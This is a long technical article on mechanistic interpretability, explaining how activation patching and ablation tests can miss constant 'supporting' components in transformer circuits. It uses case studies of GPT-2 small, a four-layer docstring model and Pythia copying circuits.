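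When Adler and colleagues removed the second code, the attention of layer-2 heads changed most, and the effect faded in later layers. The loss rose by 0.028 nats for tokens inside numbers and by 0.016 for tokens that start a word. It barely changed for punctuation and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. If a circuit deals with numbers or sequences, zeroing these heads may matter more than one would expect from the small average increase in loss.

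### Position from the causal mask

Positional information can also arise without positional embeddings. If every token could attend to every other, shuffling the other tokens would leave a head's output unchanged, because attention is a weighted sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that the causal mask breaks this symmetry because each position sums over a different set of tokens.

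In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained causal language models without explicit positional encodings. The models were competitive with standard ones, and simple classifiers could recover absolute position from their internal activations. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. Training may not be necessary, since *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that position can be recovered from a randomly initialised model with random inputs, and more accurately with more layers.

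In the simplest case, an upstream head supplies positional information by spreading its attention evenly. At position $i$, each visible token, including the first, gets a share of $1/i$. If the first token supplies a distinctive vector, that vector's strength in the head's output indicates the position. It is 50% at position 2, 10% at position 10, and 9.1% at position 11. Early positions are easy to distinguish, but neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart later in the sequence, with a difference of only about 0.01 percentage points between positions 100 and 101.

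In Adler and colleagues' data, heads 1.3 and 1.8 give the start marker less attention as the text goes on, which is what we'd expect if extra tokens diluted attention. But head 2.7 gives the marker more attention. The mask alone can't explain this increase, so at least that head must be using positional information already in the stream.

A trained circuit in GPT-2 small appears to depend on such signals. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (", which the model should complete with "CKL", one letter at a time. The circuit has eight heads. The most important is 8.11, one of four "letter mover" heads that attend to a word's initial capital and copy it. The heads have to find the first word to predict the first letter, and they have no earlier letters of the acronym to use.

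García-Carrasco and colleagues first swapped the positional embeddings of the first and third capitals, which barely changed the attention of head 8.11. Then, in each of a set of other heads, they swapped the attention that the first capital paid to the start marker with the attention that the third capital paid to it. This affected head 8.11 much more, and both swaps together changed the average prediction for the first letter to the initial of the third word. The effect was smaller for the second and third letters, where the model can use the letters it has already produced. Swaps between words closer together also had little effect. This fits the shrinking differences in the even-attention example, though García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute it more generally to a weaker corruption.

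None of the three groups in their circuit has the job of supplying position. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced every other head with its average over the dataset, the eight heads still did the task as well as the full model. All the prompts had the same token structure, so an average at each position would preserve the attention to the start marker that tells one capital from another. Zeros would delete it. (No ablation of components removes the mask itself, but zeroing the heads that turn it into a usable signal has much the same effect on later layers.)

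A trained model may also track position in words, not just in tokens. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a write-up of a few hours' work, tests whether GPT-2 small tracks which word a token belongs to. The prompts had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A classifier trained on the residual stream after layer 3 could often distinguish the second word from the third, even when both ended at the same token position. It did worse on later words.

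The write-up acknowledges that word number and token position were correlated in the training data, that the classifier may have used whether a token starts with a space, and that nothing showed that the model uses the code. If models do use codes like this, even mean ablation with a separate mean for each token position can damage them, because the same position can have different word numbers when words vary in how many tokens they contain. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing names, places and objects that are each one token long.

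### What rotary embeddings change

Rotary embeddings are now the most common way to encode position in standard attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). They add nothing to the residual stream. Each head instead rotates its queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) sets out the details: the coordinates of a vector form pairs, each pair has its own frequency, and a pair with frequency $\theta$ turns through an angle $i\theta$ at position $i$. If $R$ is the rotation for a single step, the score becomes

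$$(R^i q_i)^\top (R^j k_j) = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

Absolute position cancels, leaving only the distance $j-i$. The rotation happens inside the head, so zeroing components elsewhere in the model can't remove it.

A rotary model can therefore build a previous-token head without positional information from upstream components. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) identifies one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where heads can read only the token embeddings. The head relies mostly on the highest rotary frequencies, which change most from one token to the next.

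Such a head still needs query and key vectors to rotate. In a toy version with one pair of coordinates and a frequency of 1, these vectors are the same at every position before rotation and are set so that the score is $8\cos(i-j-1)$. At the fourth token, the head gives 95% of its attention to the third. (The score repeats after about six tokens, so a real head has to combine several frequencies.) If an upstream component supplied the vectors, zeroing it would make every score zero and reduce the attention on the third token to 25%. Replacing its output with the pooled mean, which ruined the constructed head D, would do no harm here because the vectors are part of the overall mean $m$.

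With rotary embeddings, upstream components don't need to relay relative position, but a circuit may still need other positional support. A circuit that has to find the first item in a list, or the second word of a sentence, can't do so directly from the distance between two tokens. The causal mask also remains, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* counts it as an implicit source of position. In Llama 2, Song and Zhong found a small but nonzero positional part in the residual stream. Rotary embeddings add nothing to the stream, so the model's own layers must have written it. This evidence is more limited than the evidence on GPT-2, and the lack of an early positional cluster in Gemma-2 suggests that testers can't assume the same heads will do the same job in other models.

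### Position that varies with the answer

All the positional information described so far is the same for every prompt with a given layout. GPT-2 small also passes another kind of positional information between its components, and a circuit that leaves out the source of that information is missing part of the computation.

In the "When Mary and John" example, the model has to avoid repeating "John". In Wang and colleagues' circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads write a signal at the second "John" about where the first one was. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy this signal to the last token, where it steers the name movers, the heads that produce the answer, away from John and towards Mary.

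The S-inhibition heads could be passing on John's position or the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original names but the position signal reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. They summarise all six combinations as

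$$\Delta \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position clearly counts for more than the name.

The duplicate-token and induction heads are one step upstream of the S-inhibition heads. Patching altered position signals into these earlier heads caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore supply the position signal and very little information about the name.

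Later work clarified what "position" means here. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings, and the logit difference stayed the same (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the signal isn't a token count from the start. They expected it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as whether the repeated name came first or second. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split activations into more interpretable features and concluded that the signal is whether the repeated name comes after the word "and". These last two descriptions apply to the same sentences in the standard templates.

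On any of these readings, the signal varies with the answer's position. If the sentence starts "When John and Mary", the correct answer is still Mary, but the signal flips and the name movers have to attend to the other position. The heads that write this signal therefore belong inside the circuit. By contrast, a code for "this is the fourth token" is the same in both sentences. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not check, that the duplicate-token heads copy the earlier position from the positional embeddings. If so, the available position codes would be constant support, and the circuit would select which one to copy.

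A poorly chosen reference distribution can hide this distinction. Suppose every reference sentence repeats the first name. The duplicate-token heads then write the same signal each time, so their mean output contains that signal in full. A circuit that leaves out these heads could still score well on sentences of the same form, because the averages would direct the name movers to the right place. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names partly because averages over the original task would have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

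### Support that has nothing to do with position

Because the first MLP in GPT-2 small comes so early, much of its input is the current token's embedding. One interpretation is that it acts as a second token embedding, which later heads use as input. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't prove it. They found that the first MLP was the only one whose removal on its own broke the model's performance on the indirect-object task. When they applied the three main name movers to the residual stream just after this MLP, the heads' outputs ranked the input name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time.

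Zeroing the first MLP would leave later heads with only the raw embedding and whatever the first attention layer had added. A head trained to match or copy the MLP's reworked version of the embedding may then match the wrong tokens or copy them badly. Mean ablation isn't safe either, because the MLP's output at the position of a name depends on the name, and the mean over many names no longer identifies any of them. The output can vary in this way even if the MLP is useful for hundreds of tasks, so the MLP is a supporting component in the strict sense only where the words are the same in every prompt.

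Attention to the first token is a better example of constant support. Language models often have a few extremely large values in the residual stream at particular tokens, typically including the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models use these values to draw attention to a few tokens, which contribute a nearly fixed vector, like a bias term. When the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit biases in its attention heads, the large values disappeared and the model performed equally well. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a comparison in which setting the values to zero severely degraded the models, while setting them to their means did no significant harm.

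A head could depend on this when it has no role on the current prompt. For example, at the tenth position it might give the first token a score of 6 and the other nine a score of 0, so 98% of its attention goes to the first token. If an ablation removes whatever produced that score, the other nine tokens go from about 2% of the attention to 90%. The head then writes about forty times as much of their content into the stream, and later components receive that extra content. A pooled mean would do the same damage. In GPT-2, losing the fixed vector would also disturb heads 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7, which use the first token as the reference for their positional code.

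Layer normalisation creates another kind of dependence. Before each read, GPT-2 subtracts the average coordinate from the stream vector, divides by the length of the result, and applies a learned linear map. A component can therefore affect every later read just by making the vector longer, even if no later component uses what it wrote.

Suppose the circuit's contribution $c$ has length 3 and everything else, $b$, has length 4 and is orthogonal to $c$. The whole vector has length 5, so normalisation scales $c$ to length 0.6. Setting $b$ to zero raises this to 1. If a later head gets both its queries and its keys from such vectors, its attention scores grow by a factor of $(1/0.6)^2 \approx 2.8$. With ten visible tokens, a token whose score is 2 higher than the others' would normally get 45% of the attention, but after the ablation it gets 97%. Zeroing therefore concentrates the head's attention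 more than in the full model, which may raise or lower the circuit's score depending on whether the head was attending to the right token.

A mean reduces this distortion but doesn't always remove it. If $\bar b$ is the average of $b$ and $R$ is the average squared length of its deviation from that average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar b \rVert^2 + R$$

Averages are shorter than the vectors they replace, unless those vectors never vary. If 9 of the 16 units of squared length in $b$ come from variation, replacing $b$ with its mean leaves 7, and $c$ ends up at 0.75 after normalisation. Resampling doesn't shorten $b$ on average. Adding a missing component to the circuit doesn't solve the problem in general, because every component that writes to the stream contributes to its length.

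## Finding supporting components that patching does not show

Most searches for circuit components use activation patching, which gives a score near zero to any component whose output is the same on both prompts, even if the circuit needs that output.

A patching experiment compares a normal ("clean") prompt $x$ with an altered ("corrupted") prompt $x'$. If $\ell$ is the logit difference, the score of a component $a$ is

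$$E_a = \ell\big(x \mid do(a = a(x'))\big) - \ell(x)$$

When $a(x') = a(x)$, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. Two prompts with the same template share the parts $m$, $b_p$ and $c_{s,p}$, so only the remainder $r$ can make the score nonzero. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) takes a near-zero score to mean only that the component is "not on a causal path between the corrupted input and the output difference". The component may still be on the path from the clean prompt to the answer.

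Suppose the logit difference is a product $g \cdot s$. One component supplies $s$, which depends on the names and is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. Another supplies $g$, which is 1 on both prompts. Patching $s$ takes the logit difference from 1 to −1, a score of −2. Patching $g$ changes nothing, even though setting it to zero would remove the model's preference for the right name.

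Experimenters can also patch in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. In the discussion below *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, one of the authors recommends checking both. If the answer needs two heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either head is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. Both directions miss $g$ because it is the same in both runs. Faster methods that estimate patching scores from gradients multiply the gradient by $a(x') - a(x)$, so they also give zero.

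### What patching found in the docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak found some of the heads in their docstring circuit by patching but had to find others by different means. Their model has four attention-only layers and was trained on ordinary text and Python code.

In the task, a function definition lists arguments such as `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`. The docstring then describes them one per line, and each line starts with ":param" and an argument name. After the lines for `load` and `size`, the model should predict `files`. It predicts the correct argument in about 75% of such cases.

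The model could do this by counting lines, or by finding the last documented name in the definition and moving on to the next. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure it does both to some degree. To isolate the second method, they added names to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. The model was right on 56% of these harder prompts.

The relevant names, A, B and C, appear in that order in the definition. The docstring already has lines for A and B, and the prompt ends at the third "param", so the right answer is C. The logit difference here is the logit for C minus the highest logit among the wrong names.

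Heimersheim and Janiak used three kinds of corrupted prompt.

| Corruption | What random words replace | Heads that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | C in the definition | 3.0, 3.6 |
| Random definition | A and B in the definition | 1.4, 2.0, 3.0, 3.6 |
| Random docstring | A and B in the docstring | 1.4 |

For each corruption, they first patched the whole residual stream at every layer and position to see where the relevant information was, then patched single heads to see which ones moved it. With the second corruption, for example, the information about B started at B, moved to the following comma in layer 1, to C in layer 2, and to the last "param" in layer 3.

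Together, the results suggest the following algorithm. Head 1.4 copies B from the definition to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there to C, so the vector at C records that B came before it. At the last "param", head 1.4 instead attends to B in the docstring and copies it to that position. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then use the two copies of B to attend to C, which they copy as the answer.

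### How the other heads came to light

All three corruptions change names and leave the rest of the docstring unchanged. Heimersheim and Janiak chose them to study how the model picks a name rather than how it knows that a name comes next. But the algorithm above also depends on the words that stay fixed.

At the last "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head, so it needs a previous-token head to mark the names that follow a "param". The mark is the same on clean and corrupted prompts, so patching between them does not show the head that makes it. In a quick experiment, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the second "param", the one before B, and looked through the attention patterns in layer 0. Head 0.2 mattered for the answer and attended where a previous-token head should.

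The choice of substitute matters. At one point, replacing "param" with "arg" as if the two were equivalent gave a confusing result, because head 0.2 behaves differently on certain tokens.

The mark from head 0.2 doesn't explain why head 1.4 attends much more to B than to A, since both names follow a "param". Something has to indicate which line is more recent. Swapping the positional embeddings of A and B before they reached head 1.4 barely changed its attention, even though these embeddings were the obvious candidate. Swapping the embeddings for the whole line, or allowing for positional information that layer-0 heads might have passed on, also made little difference.

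Heimersheim and Janiak then looked at head 0.4, whose attention to the start of the text falls steadily with position because of the causal mask. When they swapped this head's attention pattern between A and B, head 1.4's attention flipped to favour A. This is good evidence that head 1.4 gets its information about recency from head 0.4. But they measured the effect on head 1.4's attention, so we can't tell from the swap how much the final answer depends on head 0.4.

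Patching did show head 0.5, with effects of up to 1.1 on the logit difference. When Heimersheim and Janiak forced every token to attend only to itself in this head, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. The head therefore mostly transforms the current token's embedding into a form that later heads use, much as the first MLP may do in GPT-2. Its output varies with the names, whereas heads 0.2 and 0.4 provide constant support.

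Heimersheim and Janiak say heads 0.2 and 0.4 are "essential parts of the circuit, but won't show" any difference in their patching experiments. They add that there may be more such heads.

### What the keep-only test could detect

To test the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak kept heads 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 and resampled all the others. Head 1.2 slightly reduces how much heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to names in the docstring.

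| Heads kept | Right argument chosen |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 17% |
| The eight heads | 42% |
| The eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight, 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |

The eight heads recover about 64% of the full model's advantage over chance. Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its score to 72%, and the eight heads recover about 45% of that higher score's advantage over chance.

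This test provides very little evidence about heads 0.2 and 0.4. If the replacement prompts had the same docstring frame, as in the patching experiments, resampling these two heads would have left their outputs almost unchanged. A circuit of the other six heads should then have scored about 42% too. The evidence that the circuit needs 0.2 and 0.4 comes from the experiments that changed "param" and swapped attention patterns.

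Heimersheim and Janiak say that heads 1.0 and 2.3 seem to matter only when the model is restricted to a small set of heads. Adding heads back one at a time can therefore reveal components that patching in the full model does not, but it doesn't explain why the smaller circuit needs them.

The omission of heads 0.2 and 0.4 from Conmy and colleagues' answer key also appears in auto_circuit, a library for circuit discovery that other researchers can use. Its reference code for this circuit, *Docstring official*, has one version that lists whole heads, including 0.2 and 0.4, and another that lists connections, with none from either head. The code has a comment that 0.2 is "not included for some reason". The entry for the connection that would let head 2.0 recognise the comma after B is also empty, with a question in a comment about whether the comma varies.

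Even the version that lists whole heads could give misleading results in a zero-ablation test. When the user separates token positions, auto_circuit keeps head 0.4 only at the last "param", although the swap experiment suggested that the head's output at A and B in the docstring matters. Replacing the output at A and B with values resampled from the same frame would hardly matter, but replacing it with zeros would delete the output that head 1.4 uses.

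### Widening the set of prompts

Experimenters can follow Heimersheim and Janiak's approach more systematically by first patching between prompts that differ in more than the answer. Heimersheim and Janiak say that finding further heads would require prompts that aren't docstrings. For the indirect-object task, the corrupted prompt could be a sentence in which no name should come next. The experimenter would then have to replace the logit difference with another measure, such as the total probability of all names.

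Each new contrast takes one run per component for every pair of prompts. For the heads of GPT-2 small, that is 144 runs per pair, and more if the experimenter patches positions separately. Interpreting the results may take longer than the runs. A contrast between a docstring and a news report will also show components that recognise Python in general. It won't show constants that are present in almost any text, such as the special vector at the first token.

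New prompts can also change the result of a search without revealing anything new about the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model continues a token sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, added a mixed control, and ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

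The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections found in only one frequency band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the tokens were, so they didn't measure how much noise a change of format would add. Still, a tester who uses a wider range of prompts should repeat each search, keep what most runs find, and check whether any new component matters on the original prompts.

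That check should keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can provide support that the search did not find.

### Changing position and format

The second step is to change on purpose what ordinary prompts hold fixed. The experimenter can replace a template word with another single token, add an opening phrase that moves everything later, or swap activations between two positions in one prompt. The last option needs no corrupted prompt. If a component's output at position $q$ replaces its output at position $p$, the change is

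$$a(x,q) - a(x,p) = (b_q - b_p) + (c_{s,q} - c_{s,p}) + \big(r(x,q) - r(x,p)\big)$$

The positional part no longer cancels, so a component that supplies position can now get a nonzero score. The last bracket is unwanted, because swapping a head's whole output between A and B also swaps anything the head wrote about those names. Swapping only the attention pattern, as Heimersheim and Janiak did, avoids some of this, because it changes how much each position takes from each token but leaves the tokens' vectors unchanged.

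These experiments take little compute, but each tests only one guess about what the circuit needs, and Heimersheim and Janiak's first guess was wrong. A change of format can alter more than the experimenter intended, as with "arg". If the same information arrives from two sources, swapping either one alone may have little effect. Heimersheim and Janiak guarded against this by also swapping the embeddings and head 0.4's pattern together.

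### Tracing queries and keys upstream

The third step starts from the circuit's own heads and asks why each attends where it does. Take a head at position $i$ that attends to position $j$ when it could have attended to $j'$. Ignoring layer normalisation, the gap between the two scores is a sum over everything written upstream, including the embeddings:

$$q_i \cdot (k_j - k_{j'}) = \sum_u q_i^\top W_K\,(u_j - u_{j'})$$

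Each term is one component's share of the gap between two positions in the same prompt. A component can therefore have a large share even if its output never changes from prompt to prompt. Patching does not show such a component because it compares two prompts at the same position. Splitting the query in the same way shows which components the head depends on at its own position.

The choice of $j'$ determines which components the comparison reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head 0.2 adds 4 to head 1.4's score at any name after "param", and head 0.4 adds 2 at B in the docstring and nothing at A. Head 0.2 contributes nothing to the difference between B and A, because both names follow "param", so the whole gap of 2 comes from head 0.4. If A and B are the only serious candidates, B gets 88% of the attention. Swapping head 0.4's contributions between A and B reduces this to 12%,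 which is the kind of inversion that Heimersheim and Janiak saw. To detect head 0.2's contribution, the tester would have to compare B with a neighbouring word that doesn't follow "param".

The tester can then repeat the analysis on each supporting head to build up the supporting sub-circuit layer by layer. One run of the model provides all the vectors for a prompt, but there are many terms to inspect. A layer-9 head in GPT-2 small reads from 108 heads, 9 MLPs and 2 embeddings, so its keys and queries have 119 terms each. Pairing every query term with every key term gives about 14,000 pairs.

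The answer may not depend on a component that contributes a large share of an attention score, so the tester still has to confirm each candidate with a swap or an ablation. These shares also account only for where a head attends, so they leave out support that a head copies through its values and support that an MLP needs.

Tracing connections with patched values would bring back the original problem. Heimersheim and Janiak scored the connection between two heads by giving the later head the earlier head's corrupted output and measuring how much the later head's output changed. This works for heads that carry names, but a connection that carries the same vector on both prompts scores zero.

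### Comparing zeros with averages

Finally, the tester can ablate each component outside the circuit in several ways and compare the results. The main patterns are easy to interpret when all the prompts share one template, because each replacement keeps different parts of the component's output.

| Zeros | Pooled mean | Mean per position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Unchanged | The circuit uses constant information about position or format |
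| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | The circuit uses the overall mean as a fixed offset |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The circuit uses something that varies between prompts |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The circuit doesn't need it, or another component makes up for it |

The first two rows list the candidate supporting components. If Heimersheim and Janiak's account is right, heads 0.2 and 0.4 should fall in the first row and head 0.5 in the third. This is a prediction, because they worked mainly with resampling and do not report this comparison.

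For the heads of GPT-2 small, the comparison takes 432 ablated runs per prompt, plus the runs needed to compute the averages. It doesn't require guessing what the circuit needs, so a tester with little time might do it first and use the other steps to explain the list it produces.

A place in the first two rows doesn't prove that the circuit uses the component, because zeros can harm a model just by giving later layers unfamiliar values. The comparison also doesn't show which head reads the component's output. Ablating one component at a time misses pairs that can stand in for each other, but testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would mean 10,296 combinations for each replacement value.

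### Heads that attend alike on every prompt

A cheaper way to narrow the search is to prune the model first. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, use pruning to speed up path patching, a form of patching that replaces a component's output only on its way to a chosen later component. Their pruning score for a head is based on

$$|W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}} \rVert_2$$

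where $W$ is a weight and $X$ the activations it multiplies. Because the score depends on the difference between two prompts, it has the same blind spot as patching. Andersen and colleagues recognise that it gives negligible scores to "context-insensitive" heads, which have the same attention pattern whatever the input, and that some tasks depend on such heads. Their example is the previous-token head.

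To keep these heads, they also run an older pruning method, FLAP, which scores heads on clean prompts alone, and they merge the two sets. On a task about gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, FLAP's 35 heads restored 33% of the full model's logit difference, the contrastive method's 29 heads restored 32%, and the merged set of 48 heads restored 69%. This fits the idea that the two methods keep different kinds of heads, though the merged set might do better just because it is larger. Merging added nothing on the docstring task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the merged set had the same 133 heads as the contrastive set.

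The merged set then goes through ordinary path patching, which can lose the same heads again, because a head with identical outputs on clean and corrupted prompts scores zero even if FLAP had recovered it. On the docstring task in GPT-2 small, the merged set had 60 heads and restored 76% of the logit difference, while the final circuit had 26 heads and restored 56%. This drop doesn't identify what was lost, since a smaller circuit may do worse for many reasons.

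The evaluation couldn't have identified supporting heads outside the circuit either. Andersen and colleagues counted how many heads they recovered from a circuit that path patching had found in the full model, so the count excluded any head that path patching misses. When they measured performance, they replaced the other heads' values with values from corrupted docstrings. These have the same frame as the clean ones, so constant support from outside the circuit stayed in place.

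A head with a constant attention pattern can still have an output that varies. Path patching can find a previous-token head, for example, if the token it copies is a name that varies. It may miss a head that also copies something fixed, as head 0.2 does when it marks a name with "param". A tester using this method to look for supporting components could compare zero ablation with per-position mean ablation on the heads that only FLAP kept, before path patching can remove them.

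## Testing whether a circuit works alone

The keep-only test measures how well a chosen set of heads does the task without the other heads. The best-known example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Miller and colleagues call the most studied circuit in any language model.

### The indirect-object circuit and its score

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. The descriptions below refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

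| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Make the same link through the marked token |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |
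| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The circuit includes the heads only at the positions where they do these jobs, about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. In the keep-only test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every pair outside the circuit with an average. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, a faithfulness of 87%. At 3.10, "Mary" is about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with about 35 times in the full model.

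The 87% score reflects the circuit's 26 heads plus the average outputs that replace the other heads. These averages come from sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, so they preserve whatever those sentences share. In Wang and colleagues' example, an average removes information about which name a head writes but keeps the fact that it writes a name.

The high score therefore doesn't rule out that head 4.11 needs a fixed position tag from the less precise previous-token heads upstream of it. It does suggest that the circuit mostly doesn't need those heads to send it a copy of the previous token.

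### What the test left running

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. They left the embeddings, layer normalisation and MLPs running, and the MLPs alone hold about two thirds of the model's non-embedding weights. The test shows that the 26 heads can work without most of the other heads' prompt-specific output, but not that they can work without the rest of the model.

The later MLPs probably matter to the task, but a tester who removed only one MLP at a time could easily miss this. In the full model, the first MLP is the only one whose removal on its own breaks the task, reversing the sign of the logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues removed the other 11 together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which makes the wrong name about three times as probable as the right one.

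These removals also used averages, so they kept whatever was constant for the template. The model still failed the task, which suggests that the MLPs supply something that varies with the names. By the definition used here, that would make them part of the computation, not just constant support. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of the circuit because only attention heads move information between positions, and the task mostly consists of moving names.

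Korznikov and colleagues' test on children's stories has the opposite gap, since it left every attention head running. Both studies report a small circuit that works alone, but each test left a large part of the model in place.

### A smaller circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or some of the weaker heads in other groups. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, because its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46.

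The negative name movers probably explain much of this. They lower the score of the right name, so a circuit without them can lose some of its copying ability and still match the full model. An appendix table shows the size of the effect. Removing both negative heads from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's. (The starting value of 2.62 would be a faithfulness of only 74%. The paper doesn't explain why it differs from 3.10.)

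To catch omissions that faithfulness misses, Wang and colleagues proposed a second criterion, completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit, then for any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing about equally well. The gaps were small when $K$ was random or consisted of one whole group. But a search for bad cases found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's entire logit difference. One of the sets it found contains both previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, along with 5.5 and 10.7. Perhaps other heads in the full model can still pass on the previous token when those two are gone, but Wang and colleagues left these sets for future work.

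### The re-test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any keep-only score, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then re-ran the test of the indirect-object circuit, changing one choice at a time.

| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
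| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower |
| Ignore which positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the other order |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The difference between resampling and averaging was statistically clear when they ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated edges.

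Wang and colleagues had specified which connections between heads matter but had tested only whole heads. Testing whole heads leaves every connection between circuit heads intact, whereas an edge test keeps only the listed connections and so leaves less of the model running. Yet when Miller and colleagues also restricted the edge test to the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because this version of the test most closely matches the original claim. A possible explanation is that some of the unlisted connections reduce the model's preference for the right name.

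Keeping only the listed connections can also lower accuracy, as it did in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, where the unlisted connections helped. Whether an edge test is stricter seems to depend on whether the unlisted connections mostly help or hinder.

The effect of token positions isn't consistent either. Miller and colleagues got low scores on the docstring circuit when they kept heads only at the specified positions, and they concluded that the circuit also does significant computation at other positions. Edge ablation on this circuit also gave much better results with mean values than with resampled ones. If Heimersheim and Janiak had tested edges by resampling, they might have trusted their circuit much less.

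The last row of the table depends on whether scores are computed before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.4 and 0.5. The averages are 2.05 and 1.95, so the circuit scores 95%. But the separate scores are 85% and 500%, which average to about 293%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

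The re-test used averages and resampled values but not zeros. Averages and resampled values both preserve what is constant across the prompts, so the scores varied this much even though the constant support hardly changed. The re-test therefore can't show whether the circuit would work without that support.

### Zeros, averages and resampled values in Pythia

Bayat Makou and colleagues included zero ablation when they tested their copying circuits. Each prompt has 21 tokens: a five-token prefix, a target token, ten distractors, and the prefix again. The model has to predict the target. In the corrupted prompts, random tokens replace the second copy of the prefix, so the model has no repeated prefix to match.

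The circuits were found by resampling from the corrupted prompts, then tested with all three replacement values. For mean ablation, the averages were taken over the corrupted prompts, separately at each position. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token scores highest.

| Model | Resampled | Mean per position | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13–0.61 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02–0.25 |
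| Pythia 410M | 0.96 | 0.38 | about 0.004 or less |
| Pythia 1B | 0.93 | 0.43 | about 0.004 or less |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.15 | about 0.004 or less |

(The columns aren't perfectly comparable. The means include an extra set of very rare tokens, and the ranges for the two smallest models come from testing circuits on token frequencies other than their own. Without the rare tokens, accuracy under mean ablation was 0.14 to 0.68 across the five models.)

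In the three larger models, the circuits work well with resampled values, much less well with averages, and hardly at all with zeros. The drop from resampled values to averages has a cause other than the loss of constant support, so these results are weaker evidence for constant support than they first appear.

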